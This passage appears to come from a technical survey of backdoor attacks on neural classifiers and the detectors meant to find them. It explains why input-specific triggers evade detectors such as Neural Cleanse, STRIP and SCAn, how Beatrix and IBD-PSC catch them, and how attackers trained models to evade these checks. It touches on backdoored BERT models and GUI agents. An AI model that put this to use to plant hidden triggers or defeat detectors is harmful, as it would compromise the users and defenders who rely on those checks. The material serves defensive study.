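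*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* starts from a model that someone else has already trained. The researchers extracted 89 models from 38,387 Android apps. A model in an app can make predictions but usually can't be trained further, so they rebuilt it in a trainable form and checked that it gave the same outputs. They then gathered pictures that matched the model's labels, hid text in some of them, retrained the model and converted it back. The attacker doesn't need the original training data, because the app's category labels show which kinds of pictures to collect. But the attacker does need enough access to replace the model inside the victim's app, which is a demanding requirement.

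In preliminary tests on four standard networks, the attack succeeded 89.5% to 95.7% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by 2.7 to 8.8 points, with the largest losses on the two small networks designed for phones. ISSBA lowered clean accuracy by less than one point when its poisoned images were part of the original training. Retraining a finished model on substitute data may explain some of the difference, since a fixed white square reduced accuracy even more.

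### Text and vision-language models

Backdoors also exist for text, including one that learns which words to substitute. A text trigger could vary with its input if a language model added a sentence continuing each passage. As with BaN's patches, variety alone would not make each sentence work only in its own passage. A classifier might learn to recognise the language model's style, and a sentence written for one passage would then activate the backdoor in any other.

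Cross-trigger mode would carry over to text easily. The attacker would attach a sentence written for one passage to another passage and keep the correct label. The diversity loss would be harder to adapt because it measures distances between pixel values, which training can change gradually, whereas a word is either replaced or not. The attacker could instead measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a model, but would also need a way to pass gradients through the choice of words.

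A vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in words, poses less of a problem. The diversity loss depends only on the pictures and their triggers, so its formula could stay the same. The attacker would have to replace the classification loss with one that compares the model's answer with the text the attacker wants. The cross-trigger examples would need correct answers instead of correct labels, and the attacker would have to decide whether a trigger should also fail when the picture stays the same but the question changes.

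## Why do detectors that look for a shared pattern miss it?

Most backdoor detectors from 2018 to 2021 look for a feature shared by all triggered images, such as a pattern that works on every image or a cluster of unusual activations inside the model. In the input-aware attack, the classifier gives the target label only when the trigger was made for that image, so no single trigger works on every image. Some detectors inspect the model before it is used, while others examine the images it later receives.

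### Scanning the model before use

Neural Cleanse works by trigger inversion. For each label *c*, it looks for the trigger *t*, with mask *m* and pattern *p*, that minimises

L(f(B(x, t)), c) + λ·|m|

over the defender's clean images *x*. The first term is small when the candidate trigger sends the images to label *c*, and the second grows with the size of the mask. During the search, Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ so that the candidate still works on more than 99% of the images. The result is one mask size for each label.

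An outlier test then compares the sizes. If *M* is the median mask size and MAD is the median distance of the sizes from *M*, a label with mask size *s* has the anomaly index

|s − M| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) uses the index of the smallest mask as the index of the whole model.

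Suppose nine clean labels need masks of sizes 60 to 100, in steps of 5, while a backdoor lets a mask of size 16 send every image to "airplane". The median of the ten sizes is 77.5 and the MAD is 12.5, which becomes 18.5 when multiplied by the standard factor of 1.4826. "Airplane" is 61.5 below the median, so its index is 61.5/18.5 ≈ 3.3 and it stands out. In the six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested, the index was always above 3.

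The input-aware attack makes the search fail before the outlier test begins. Every image has its own small trigger for "airplane", but the search needs one mask and one pattern that work on all of them. It therefore has to cover each image with something the model classifies as an airplane, just as it would for a clean label. If this takes a mask of size 62, "airplane" has an index of only 0.8. Nguyen and Tran give the same explanation for their results, in which the index stayed below 2 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Without cross-trigger mode, the index was 9.43, so varied triggers alone would not have been enough to avoid detection.

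A defender can't fix the method by searching for a separate trigger on each image, because ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples too, and finding one would not show that the model has a backdoor. Wang and colleagues call a change that works on only one image an adversarial attack and reserve the word "backdoor" for a trigger that works on arbitrary images, a definition that excludes the input-aware attack.

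Passing Neural Cleanse is fairly weak evidence that a backdoor is hard to find, because the method also misses some fixed patches. In *ABS* (2019), Liu, Lee and colleagues put a yellow rectangle on CIFAR-10 images as the trigger for "airplane". Depending on its random starting point, Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and produced a shape like an airplane's wing the other 40%. With one network design, Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor whose patch covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. *Pick your Poison* (2023) also describes searches that get stuck and miss the kind of patches Neural Cleanse was designed to find.

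*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that the threshold of 2 also sometimes leads to very high false positive rates. False alarms should be expected in a model with many labels. If the mask sizes of clean labels follow a normal distribution, each label has about a 2.3% chance of falling far enough below the median to be flagged, so a clean model with 43 labels would produce about one false alarm on average.

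ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) starts from the model's neurons. Liu and colleagues run the model on a clean image, then vary one neuron's activation while holding the others in its layer at their observed values. In their example, increasing a neuron's activation from 20 to 70 raises the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the model's answer. A neuron is suspicious if it has this effect on every image, so they record the smallest increase in the score across the images. They then select neurons that raise one label's score much more than any other's, because neurons that respond to ordinary features often raise the scores of several labels.

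To confirm a suspect neuron, ABS searches for an input pattern that drives the neuron to the suspicious value, then stamps this pattern on clean images. If the images all switch to the same label, ABS reports a backdoor. In tests on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, ABS detected over 90% of the backdoored models in most settings, using one clean image per label.

Liu and colleagues state that ABS assumes a trigger works on almost any image and that stimulating a single neuron is enough to raise the target label's score. They warn that more advanced attacks may break these assumptions. The input-aware attack is designed to break the first. Ma and colleagues argue that it also breaks the second, because different triggers spread the abnormal activity over several neurons. Even if one late neuron responded whenever a trigger matched its image, ABS would probably dismiss it, because no single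 input pattern could activate that neuron on every clean image, although stimulating it directly would raise the target label's score.

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) detects backdoors from a model's output probabilities on a few query inputs, without searching for a trigger. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) train a large set of "shadow" models for the same task as the suspect model, some clean and some with backdoors. They draw the backdoor settings at random from a broad range, a method they call jumbo learning. A second network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell backdoored shadow models from clean ones by their outputs on the same queries. Training also adjusts the queries to make those outputs more revealing.

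The defender needs only the suspect model's outputs and a small clean dataset for training the shadow models. Xu and colleagues report an average AUC of 97% with ten queries and a clean dataset 2% the size of the suspect model's training set. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

MNTD relies on the assumption that an unknown backdoor affects a model's outputs in much the same way as the backdoors in its shadow models. The shadow backdoors come from ordinary data poisoning, without a trigger generator or cross-trigger mode. The meta-classifier is therefore not trained on input-aware models, though MNTD can still be run on them. A defender could add input-aware models to the shadow set, but this would take a lot of compute, because MNTD uses thousands of shadow models and each new one would have to be trained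 jointly with a generator.

### Testing each image as it arrives

STRIP leaves the model alone and checks incoming images. Gao and colleagues blend the image with *N* clean ones and measure how uncertain the model is about each blend. For the *n*th blend, if the model gives class *i* the probability *yᵢ*, the entropy in bits is

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

The image's score is the average of *Hₙ* over all the blends. A prediction of 99% for one class and 1% for another has an entropy of 0.08 bits, while an even split between two classes has 1 bit.

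A fixed trigger keeps the score low because the model stays sure of the target label whatever else is in the picture. Here is an invented example with four blends:

| Image | With a truck | With a ship | With a cat | With a dog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.30 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Frog with a fixed trigger | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Frog with its own input-specific trigger | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.30 | 0.98 |

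The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. In one CIFAR-10 test by Gao and colleagues, clean images had an average score of 0.97, and a threshold of 0.28 rejected 1% of them. With that threshold, STRIP would catch the frog with the fixed trigger and let the other two through.

The method fails at the blending step when triggers are input-specific. Adding a truck to the picture weakens the frog's trigger and changes the image that the trigger has to match. Cross-trigger mode has trained the classifier to ignore a trigger that doesn't match, so the classifier judges the confusing mixture of frog and truck instead. Nguyen and Tran found that the entropies of their triggered images covered a similar range to those of clean images.

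Other results support the view that the mismatch matters more than how the triggers look. Gao and colleagues trained ten different triggers for the same label into one model, and STRIP detected them all without error. It did equally well when the trigger was a cartoon picture blended faintly over the whole image. STRIP could detect these triggers despite their variety and wide coverage because each one worked on any picture. Gao and colleagues don't expect it to detect a fixed trigger that works only on certain classes. They also exclude input-specific attacks, reasoning that such an attacker might prefer adversarial examples.

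SentiNet automates the cut-and-paste check. According to Ma and colleagues, it cuts out the connected region that a Grad-CAM heatmap highlights most strongly and pastes it onto clean images. This detects the trigger if it occupies one compact region and also activates the backdoor on other images.

A detector that cuts out a suspicious region and tests it on other images can miss the input-aware attack. The attack's triggers cover separate parts of the picture, so the cut-out may contain only a fragment, and even a complete trigger would usually do nothing on another image. When Nguyen and Tran compared Grad-CAM heatmaps on road signs, the highlighted area sat on the trigger for BadNets and two later attacks, revealing it, but spread over the picture for their own attack.

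The paper concludes that its attack avoids any defence based on inspecting heatmaps, but a few heatmaps are not enough to show this. A diffuse heatmap does defeat a program that needs a compact region to cut out. But if clean images of the same class usually produce compact heatmaps, a diffuse one could be a clue, and a defender could measure diffuseness without pasting any part of the image elsewhere.

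### Grouping images by their activations

Activation Clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, examines a set of images, some of them triggered. For each label, it collects the activations of all images with that label, compresses them to a few numbers per image, and splits them into two groups. The grouping algorithm always returns two groups, so the method must also test whether they are really distinct.

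It does so with a silhouette score, which compares an image's average distance *a* to its own group with its average distance *b* to the other:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, the score is 0.75 and the groups are clearly separate. If *a* is still 1 but *b* is only 1.1, the score is 0.09 and the division is probably arbitrary. A high average score suggests that the label contains both genuine and triggered images.

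This relies on the trigger dominating the activations. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Demon in the Variant* how strongly a fixed trigger can do so. They stamped a box on 200 GTSRB images from a single class, or 0.5% of the training set, and gave them the target label. The trained model then assigned that label to 54.6% of images from all classes and 98.7% of random pictures belonging to no class when they carried the box. The network had learned to recognise the box almost independently of the traffic sign, so triggered images formed a separate group.

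Tang and colleagues then removed this dominance without changing the trigger. They added cover images, which carried the box but came from other classes and kept their correct labels. The classifier's response to the box now had to depend on what else the image showed. With 2% of the training data mislabelled and cover images making up another 0.1%, the attack succeeded on 97% of images from the chosen class, while the classifier gave the target label to only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes.

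In Tang and colleagues' attack, the activations of triggered images overlapped with those of genuine images of the target class. They conclude that Activation Clustering, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SentiNet all fail to stop it. The attack's cover images resemble the cross-trigger examples in the input-aware attack, since both penalise the classifier for responding to a trigger regardless of the rest of the image. Unlike the input-aware attack, however, this one used the same box as the trigger on every image. Detectors can therefore fail against a single fixed trigger if its effect depends on the rest of the image.

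Tang and colleagues built the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn) to detect this attack. They treat an image's activations as the sum of two parts, one for the identity of its class, such as a particular road sign, and one for variation such as lighting or angle. They assume that the variation follows the same distribution in every class and estimate that distribution from clean images. For each label, SCAn then tests whether the activations fit one group or a mixture of two groups with different centres.

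Ma and colleagues show that, under SCAn's assumptions, the test statistic comes down to

(n₁n₂ / N) · d²

where *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of clean and triggered images, *N* is their total, and *d* is the distance between the centres of the two groups, relative to the normal variation. With 900 clean images, 100 triggered ones and a distance of 2, the statistic is 90 × 4 = 360. If the distance shrinks to 0.2, it drops to 3.6. It also drops when triggered images are rare: with only five of them and a distance of 2, it is about 20.

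According to Ma and colleagues, input-specific triggers defeat SCAn mainly by bringing the centres of the two groups closer together. The groups may still differ in their spread or in how their features vary together, but SCAn assumes the same spread for both and compares only their centres. It also assumes normal distributions, but about 60% of the features failed a test of normality. Even against the attacks it was built for, SCAn needs roughly 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable, so an attacker could get past a login check dozens of times first.

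Both clustering methods need triggered images. Without the training data, a customer would have to collect the images the deployed model receives and hope that the attacker has already used the backdoor.

### The same detectors with both kinds of trigger

Ma and colleagues compared all seven detectors on input-aware backdoors and on universal ones. They trained one input-aware model for each possible target label, or 43 models on GTSRB and 10 on CIFAR-10. As a control, they trained one model for each of four fixed triggers per label, or 172 models on GTSRB and 40 on CIFAR-10. They tested ABS and MNTD, which can only classify a whole model, on 100 backdoored and 100 clean models. They tested STRIP and SentiNet on 4,000 images from each dataset, half of which contained triggers.

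They scored each detector by its F1. Recall *R* is the share of infected items that the detector flags, precision *P* is the share of flagged items that really are infected, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The scores here are percentages:

| Detector | What it judges | GTSRB, universal | GTSRB, input-specific | CIFAR-10, universal | CIFAR-10, input-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Labels | 75.4 | 12.4 | 66.7 | 30.8 |
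| ABS | Models | 87.7 | 32.7 | 63.2 | 42.3 |
| MNTD | Models | 85.8 | 69.4 | 77.3 | 60.4 |
| Activation Clustering | Labels | 92.5 | 11.1 | 79.1 | 42.1 |
| SCAn | Labels | 96.2 | 36.9 | 91.4 | 47.1 |
| STRIP | Images | 91.9 | 29.7 | 91.7 | 28.3 |
| SentiNet | Images | 93.8 | 0 | 93.5 | 0 |

Ma and colleagues had to write their own versions of Activation Clustering and SentiNet and adapt SCAn to different software. In the control test with universal triggers on GTSRB, all three detectors scored above 90, so faulty code is unlikely to be why their scores fell so sharply with input-specific triggers.

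Scores in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the share of infected items differs. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7 when half of the items are infected, as in the tests of models and images, but only 4.5 when one label in 43 is infected. Neural Cleanse's 12.4 on GTSRB is therefore better than flagging every label, while ABS's 32.7 is far worse than flagging every model.

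Neural Cleanse still did better than chance on GTSRB. It flagged 86 of the 1,849 labels in the 43 models, and 8 of these were among the 43 real targets. Flagging 86 labels at random would have hit two on average. The backdoor may make the target label slightly easier to reach with a universal pattern, perhaps because some borrowed triggers still work. But Neural Cleanse raised more than nine false alarms for every real target it found, so a customer could hardly use the result.

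Activation Clustering failed differently, by flagging too many clean labels. It caught 74.4% of the infected labels on GTSRB, but its precision was 6%, so it flagged more than 500 labels to find 32 infected ones. Ma and colleagues explain that the activations of clean and triggered images are harder to separate. That would account for missed labels, but not for so many false alarms. The silhouette score used as the cut-off for flagging a label may also have contributed, since a lower cut-off flags more labels, both infected and clean.

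STRIP flagged 23% of triggered road signs, and its precision of 41.9% implies that it flagged about 32% of clean ones. So triggered images were less likely than clean ones to have suspiciously low entropy. With universal triggers, STRIP flagged 86.7% of triggered images and about 2% of clean ones.

MNTD lost the least on both datasets, about 16 points on GTSRB and 17 on CIFAR-10. MNTD doesn't look for a shared pattern, so this fits the explanation that the other detectors fail because they depend on one. On GTSRB, its precision rose from 81.5% for universal triggers to 91.8% for input-specific ones, while its recall fell from 90.8% to 55.8%. With 100 clean models in each test, that would mean false alarms fell from about 21 to about 5. A stricter cut-off could therefore explain part of the lost recall.

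On CIFAR-10, however, MNTD found fewer backdoored models and raised more false alarms, so it was worse at separating backdoored models from clean ones. Its F1 of 60.4 is below the 66.7 that a defender would get by rejecting every model. MNTD held up better than the other detectors, but these results don't make it a reliable detector of input-aware backdoors.

In their abstract, Ma and colleagues report 91.1% for their detector, Beatrix, on input-specific triggers, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. The lower figure is SCAn's score on GTSRB labels. The comparison leaves out MNTD's 69.4% on the same dataset, perhaps because MNTD, unlike Beatrix, can't identify the infected label.

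Ma and colleagues' explanation also leaves out the results they got when they used SCAn to judge images one at a time. SCAn scored 75.3% on GTSRB, down from 91.4% with universal triggers, and 33.0% on CIFAR-10. To reach the GTSRB score, it flagged about 38% of the clean images and took 13.58 seconds per image, compared with 0.04 seconds for STRIP. The gap between the two datasets suggests that the centres of the clean and triggered groups don't always move as close together as the explanation implies.

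The detectors also did poorly against ISSBA, the hidden-text attack. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Neural Cleanse scored 21.9, STRIP 24.6 and SentiNet 0, while Activation Clustering and SCAn each scored about 51. ISSBA has no cross-trigger mode, but most of its triggers still fail on ImageNet when borrowed from another image. Ma and colleagues did not test universal triggers as a control on this dataset, so the larger images and greater number of classes could explain part of the detectors' poor performance.

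Nguyen and Tran report that their models again passed every test in the all-to-all version of the input-aware attack. This adds little evidence about input-specific triggers, because several of the detectors assume a single target label. Xu and colleagues say that neither Neural Cleanse nor STRIP covers all-to-all attacks, even when the trigger is fixed.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, trace a related failure to a similar assumption. Earlier trigger inversion methods searched for a static pixel pattern, so they also missed triggers that change the style of the whole image. Like WaNet's warp, such a trigger can follow one fixed rule and still change different pixels in each picture.

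All seven detectors date from 2018 to 2021, so their scores show how an assumption failed, not how well current methods work. Researchers still use some of them as baselines. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a study of backdoors in pretrained vision encoders, runs Neural Cleanse with 300 search steps per class and an extra penalty on uneven masks. The penalty makes the search favour compact patches even more than the original did. If a new attack evades such a test, a small universal patch probably doesn't activate it, but a detector that relies on other evidence might still find it.

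## What can still reveal a triggered input?

An image of a frog that the classifier labels "airplane" still lacks the features of a real airplane, even if its trigger is unique to that image. A defender can therefore compare a suspicious image with clean images of the same label, without needing a second triggered image. Beatrix, a detector by Ma and colleagues, compares the classifier's internal activations for these images.

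### How a Gram matrix describes an image

Each layer of an image classifier has many channels, and each channel responds to a particular visual feature. A channel's output is a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where the feature appears. The layer's Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of channels. Beatrix computes it by multiplying the two feature maps position by position and adding up the products:

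Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ · aⱼₖ

Here *aᵢₖ* is the activation of channel *i* at position *k*. The entry is large when channels *i* and *j* are active in the same places. When *i* = *j*, it measures how active channel *i* is overall.

Here is an invented layer with only two channels, one for wings and one for bare metal, and two positions, left and right. The classifier labels all four images "airplane":

| Image | Wing channel (left, right) | Metal channel (left, right) | Wing × wing | Wing × metal | Metal × metal |
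|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane on the left | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Airplane on the right | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Triggered frog | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Triggered truck | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In both groups, the average activation of each channel is 1 at each position, so a detector that compares only the groups' centres, as SCAn does, would find no distance between them. The Gram matrix separates every triggered image from every clean one, because the wing and the metal are in the same place in real airplanes.

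Ma and colleagues derive the general rule. If a group of activation vectors *x* has mean *u* and covariance *S*, its average Gram matrix is

E(xxᵀ) = uuᵀ + S

Two groups with the same mean therefore have different average Gram matrices if their activations vary together in different ways. In the example, the means contribute 2 to the wing × metal entry for both groups. The covariance adds 2 for the airplanes, giving 4, and subtracts 2 for the triggered images, giving 0.

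Beatrix also computes higher-order Gram matrices. For order *p*, it raises every activation to the power *p*, multiplies and adds as before, and takes the *p*th root of the result. This gives strong activations more weight, which helps distinguish a weak response across the whole image from a single strong one. Suppose one channel has the activations 2, 2, 2, 2 and another has 4, 0, 0, 0. Both have a diagonal entry of 16 in the ordinary Gram matrix, but at order 2 the first channel's entry is √64 = 8 and the second's is √256 = 16.

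Ma and colleagues tried orders up to 9. Adding orders beyond the first four increased the time per image without further reducing false alarms, so they used four in most of their tests.

### Scoring a single image

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 different pairs of channels, including each channel paired with itself, so four orders give 525,312 numbers per image. Thirty clean images are far too few to estimate how so many numbers vary together. Beatrix therefore uses the clean images of one class to compute a separate normal range for each number.

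The range runs from 10 MADs below the median to 10 MADs above it, where the MAD (also used in Neural Cleanse) is the median distance from the median. A number's deviation is 0 if it falls inside the range, and otherwise its distance to the nearer limit divided by that limit. The image's score is the average deviation over all its numbers.

Suppose each of the three entries in the two-channel example has a median of 4 and a MAD of 0.1 for clean airplanes, so the range is 3 to 5. The triggered frog's wing × metal entry is 0, which gives a deviation of (3 − 0)/3 = 1. Its other two entries have no deviation, so the frog's score is 0.33. Both airplanes score 0.

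To set the threshold, the defender repeatedly holds back some of the clean images, learns the ranges from the rest, and scores the ones held back. If 95% of these scores fall below the threshold, it should falsely flag about 5% of clean images.

Medians also protect the defender if some of the supposedly clean images carry triggers. Beatrix still worked when up to 5 of the 30 images in a class were contaminated. When Ma and colleagues replaced the median and MAD with the mean and variance, the F1 score for single CIFAR-10 images fell from 97.2 to 86.0.

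### Naming the infected label

A defender who has collected many images can also try to identify which label the attacker targeted. For each label, Beatrix uses the deviation scores to split the images into a normal group and a suspicious one, then tests whether the two groups come from the same distribution. Every label may have a few odd clean images, but the target label's suspicious group should come from a different distribution than its normal group.

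The test uses a kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two images' representations. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel

k(x, x′) = exp(−β‖x − x′‖²)

which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. The basic statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the similarity is 0.8 within each group but 0.3 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0. If it is 0.8 everywhere, the result is 0. Beatrix uses a version with two penalty terms that make it work better when the groups are small or unequal in size.

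Unlike SCAn's test, this one makes no assumptions about how the activations are distributed. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a test based on normal distributions, the F1 score for infected labels on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9 to 15.4.

Beatrix finally compares the labels with each other, using the same kind of anomaly index as Neural Cleanse but with a stricter threshold of about 7.4. This fails in an all-to-all attack because every label is infected, so none stands out. Most of the raw test values were still much larger than those of clean labels in single-target models, but a defender would need such models to make this comparison.

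### How well Beatrix works

Ma and colleagues ran Beatrix on the input-aware models that had defeated the older detectors:

| What Beatrix judges | GTSRB recall | GTSRB precision | GTSRB F1 | CIFAR-10 recall | CIFAR-10 precision | CIFAR-10 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8 | 99.0% | 95.4% | 97.2 |
| Labels | 95.3% | 87.2% | 91.1 | 100% | 83.3% | 90.9 |

On GTSRB, Beatrix found 41 of the 43 infected labels and raised six false alarms among 1,806 clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it found all ten and raised two false alarms among 90. With universal triggers, its F1 for single images was 98.1 on GTSRB and 97.2 on CIFAR-10, so it did no worse with input-specific triggers. This is expected, because Beatrix compares each image only with clean ones.

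The scores for single images depend on a test set in which half the images carry triggers. The CIFAR-10 figures imply that Beatrix flagged nearly 5% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 carried a trigger, a defender checking 100,000 images would flag 99 of the 100 triggered ones and about 4,800 clean ones. The GTSRB figures imply a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, which would mean about 200 flagged clean images in the same situation.

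Beatrix also detected ISSBA, the hidden-text attack, on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Its F1 score was 98.7 for individual images and 91.9 for infected labels, of which it found 17 of 20 with no false alarms. WaNet's warp was somewhat harder to detect. Beatrix caught 89.9% of the warped CIFAR-10 images at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Triggers in text were harder still for Beatrix to detect. Ma and colleagues backdoored BERT, a language model, that they had trained to recognise toxic comments. In one attack, a second language model continues each comment with a new sentence, which serves as the trigger. Beatrix caught 75.2% of these comments at a 5% false alarm rate, and 89.8% in another attack that swaps letters for lookalike characters. The first attack does nothing to stop a sentence generated for one comment from working as a trigger in another.

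To use Beatrix, a defender needs access to the model's internal activations and some images known to be mostly clean. Customers who can only send images to somebody else's model and receive labels therefore can't use it. Eight clean images per class were enough for Beatrix to identify the infected label. Once it has learned the normal ranges, it scores each image in about 35 microseconds, over a thousand times faster than STRIP.

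### An attacker who anticipates Beatrix

The input-aware attack was published before Beatrix, so these results don't show what happens when an attacker prepares for it. Ma and colleagues therefore trained new input-aware models under increasing pressure to make the activations of triggered images resemble those of clean images from the target class. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Pressure to match clean activations | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
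|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 92.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 87.2% |
| Light | 91.8% | 96.2% | 94.3% | 76.6% |
| Medium | 89.8% | 94.6% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Heavy | 69.5% | 85.1% | 40.5% | 14.0% |

Under heavy pressure, Beatrix missed most triggered images, but the classifier was too inaccurate for a customer to accept. With even more pressure, clean accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. On GTSRB, a similar loss of clean accuracy, from 98.5% to 79.7%, helped the attacker less, and Beatrix still caught 81.0% of triggered images at a 1% false alarm rate.

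The medium setting is more worrying, although Ma and colleagues stress the large loss of accuracy. It lowers clean accuracy by about three points compared with the lightest setting, and nearly half the triggered images get past the stricter threshold. A customer who doesn't know how accurate the model should be might not notice the drop. An attacker who can submit several pictures needs only one to get through. If each picture had an independent 51.7% chance of being caught, at least one of three would pass 86% of the time.

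The defender can catch more triggered images by accepting more false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Beatrix caught 83.3% of the triggered images in the medium setting, but it would also wrongly flag five times as many clean images as at a 1% rate.

In the experiment, evading Beatrix this way reduced accuracy, and the loss became too large for the attack to be practical before detection failed completely. But Ma and colleagues tried one training method on two datasets of small images, and a better method might hide the triggers with a smaller loss.

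### Brightening the image

Other detectors change the image or the model and check whether the predicted label stays the same. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes five copies of an image by multiplying all its pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, with a cap of 1 (pure white). A pixel of 0.4 turns white in every copy, while a pixel of 0.1 turns white only in the last. The score is the share of copies that keep the original image's predicted label, and a high score is suspicious. The method needs only predicted labels, so customers can use it on a model they cannot look inside.

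Guo and colleagues found that as an image gets brighter, a backdoored model tends to change its predicted label if the image is clean but keep it if the image contains a trigger. They attribute this to the model overfitting to the trigger. Their mathematical argument applies to a simplified model trained on nearly as many triggered images as clean ones, whereas the input-aware attack adds triggers to only about a tenth of its training images.

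They did not test the input-aware attack, but they did test ISSBA. SCALE-UP's AUC was 94.5% on CIFAR-10, where STRIP's was 49.8%. (An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.)

An attacker can train a model to evade SCALE-UP. When Guo and colleagues did this with a BadNets model, SCALE-UP's AUC fell to 46.7%, but adding a little random noise to the image stopped many of the triggers from working. They also report that SCALE-UP may fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB, possibly because the classifier's labels for clean images also stay the same during the check.

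### Amplifying the model

Pixel values have a maximum, and brightening an image can wash out the trigger. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids the pixel limit by amplifying numbers inside the model instead. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise each channel's activations, multiply them by one learned number and add another. IBD-PSC multiplies both learned numbers by 1.5 in several of the last layers. It makes five altered copies of the model, each with one more amplified layer than the one before.

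The defender uses 100 clean images to decide how many layers to amplify in the first copy, adding layers until that copy gets more than 60% of the images wrong. The defender then runs each suspicious image through all five copies and averages the probabilities they give to the label that the original model chose. If this average is above 0.9, the defender treats the image as triggered. A clean image of a frog might receive "frog" probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.36, while a triggered frog image that the original model labels "airplane" keeps a probability near 1 for that label.

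Hou and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that enough amplification pushes any image towards the target label. A clean frog image then loses its original label, while a triggered one already has the target label and keeps it. By this reasoning, clean images of airplanes, the target class, should also keep their label and cause false alarms. In most of the experiments they did not, which Hou and colleagues call unexpected. With WaNet, however, IBD-PSC flagged 69.2% of clean images from the target class and 8.2% of those from other classes, a gap that an average false-alarm rate can hide.

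### Conflicting scores on the input-aware attack

Hou and colleagues compared four detectors on input-aware models. One of them, TeCo, checks how consistently a prediction withstands different kinds of image corruption. The ImageNet subset has 200 classes:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 AUC | CIFAR-10 F1 | ImageNet subset AUC | ImageNet subset F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 96.2% | 90.7 | 52.8% | 41.9 |
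| TeCo | 90.9% | 92.0 | 92.7% | 92.0 |
| SCALE-UP | 96.7% | 86.9 | 32.2% | 3.0 |
| IBD-PSC | 98.3% | 95.2 | 99.4% | 99.6 |

IBD-PSC also did well on GTSRB, with an AUC of 97.0% and an F1 of 97.1.

SCALE-UP works on CIFAR-10 but fails on the larger images, with an AUC of 32.2%. There, triggered images usually lost their labels more readily than clean ones when brightened, the opposite of the pattern the method relies on. Brightening changes the image that the trigger has to match, so it could plausibly disable an input-specific trigger. It is unclear why the triggers survived on CIFAR-10.

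STRIP's AUC of 96.2% on CIFAR-10 is even harder to explain, because it contradicts both the F1 of 28.3 from Ma and colleagues and the original tests by Nguyen and Tran. Hou and colleagues themselves cite the input-aware attack as one that easily gets around STRIP's assumption. A different threshold can change an F1 considerably, but an AUC this high means the entropies of clean and triggered inputs hardly overlapped.

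STRIP may have detected the triggers in Hou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model because they were partly reusable, which could happen if the cross-trigger mode was weakly trained. The model's cross-trigger accuracy would show whether they were reusable. If they were, the other CIFAR-10 scores in the table may be too high as well. The ImageNet result is better evidence for IBD-PSC and TeCo, because STRIP did little better than guessing there, as it should against non-reusable triggers.

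The two teams also got different results for WaNet on CIFAR-10, where SCALE-UP's AUC was about 92% in Guo and colleagues' tests but 67.2% in Hou and colleagues'. These gaps suggest that a detector's score depends heavily on how the experimenter trained the backdoored model, and that one table of results isn't enough to tell which detector is best.

Hou and colleagues tested IBD-PSC against attackers who prepare for it. Its AUC stayed above 93% in 11 of 12 runs and was 81.9% in the other, which used WaNet. The runs used BadNets, WaNet and BATT, so they don't show how an input-aware attacker would fare.

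Results on other attacks are less encouraging. *IU* (2026) tests a barely perceptible attack with several target labels. When the attacker had poisoned 0.39% of the training images, IBD-PSC's AUC was 75% and SCALE-UP's was 46%. *IDEA* (2026) tests detectors on GUI agents, AI systems that operate software through its graphical interface. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, IBD-PSC caught only 0.5% of triggered inputs on average and TeCo 0.2%, compared with 97.2% for a detector designed for such agents. With pop-up windows as triggers, IBD-PSC had an AUC of 89.5% but caught 2.6% at that false-alarm rate. A detector with a high AUC can therefore be of little use to a defender who can tolerate few false alarms.

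### Following an image through the layers

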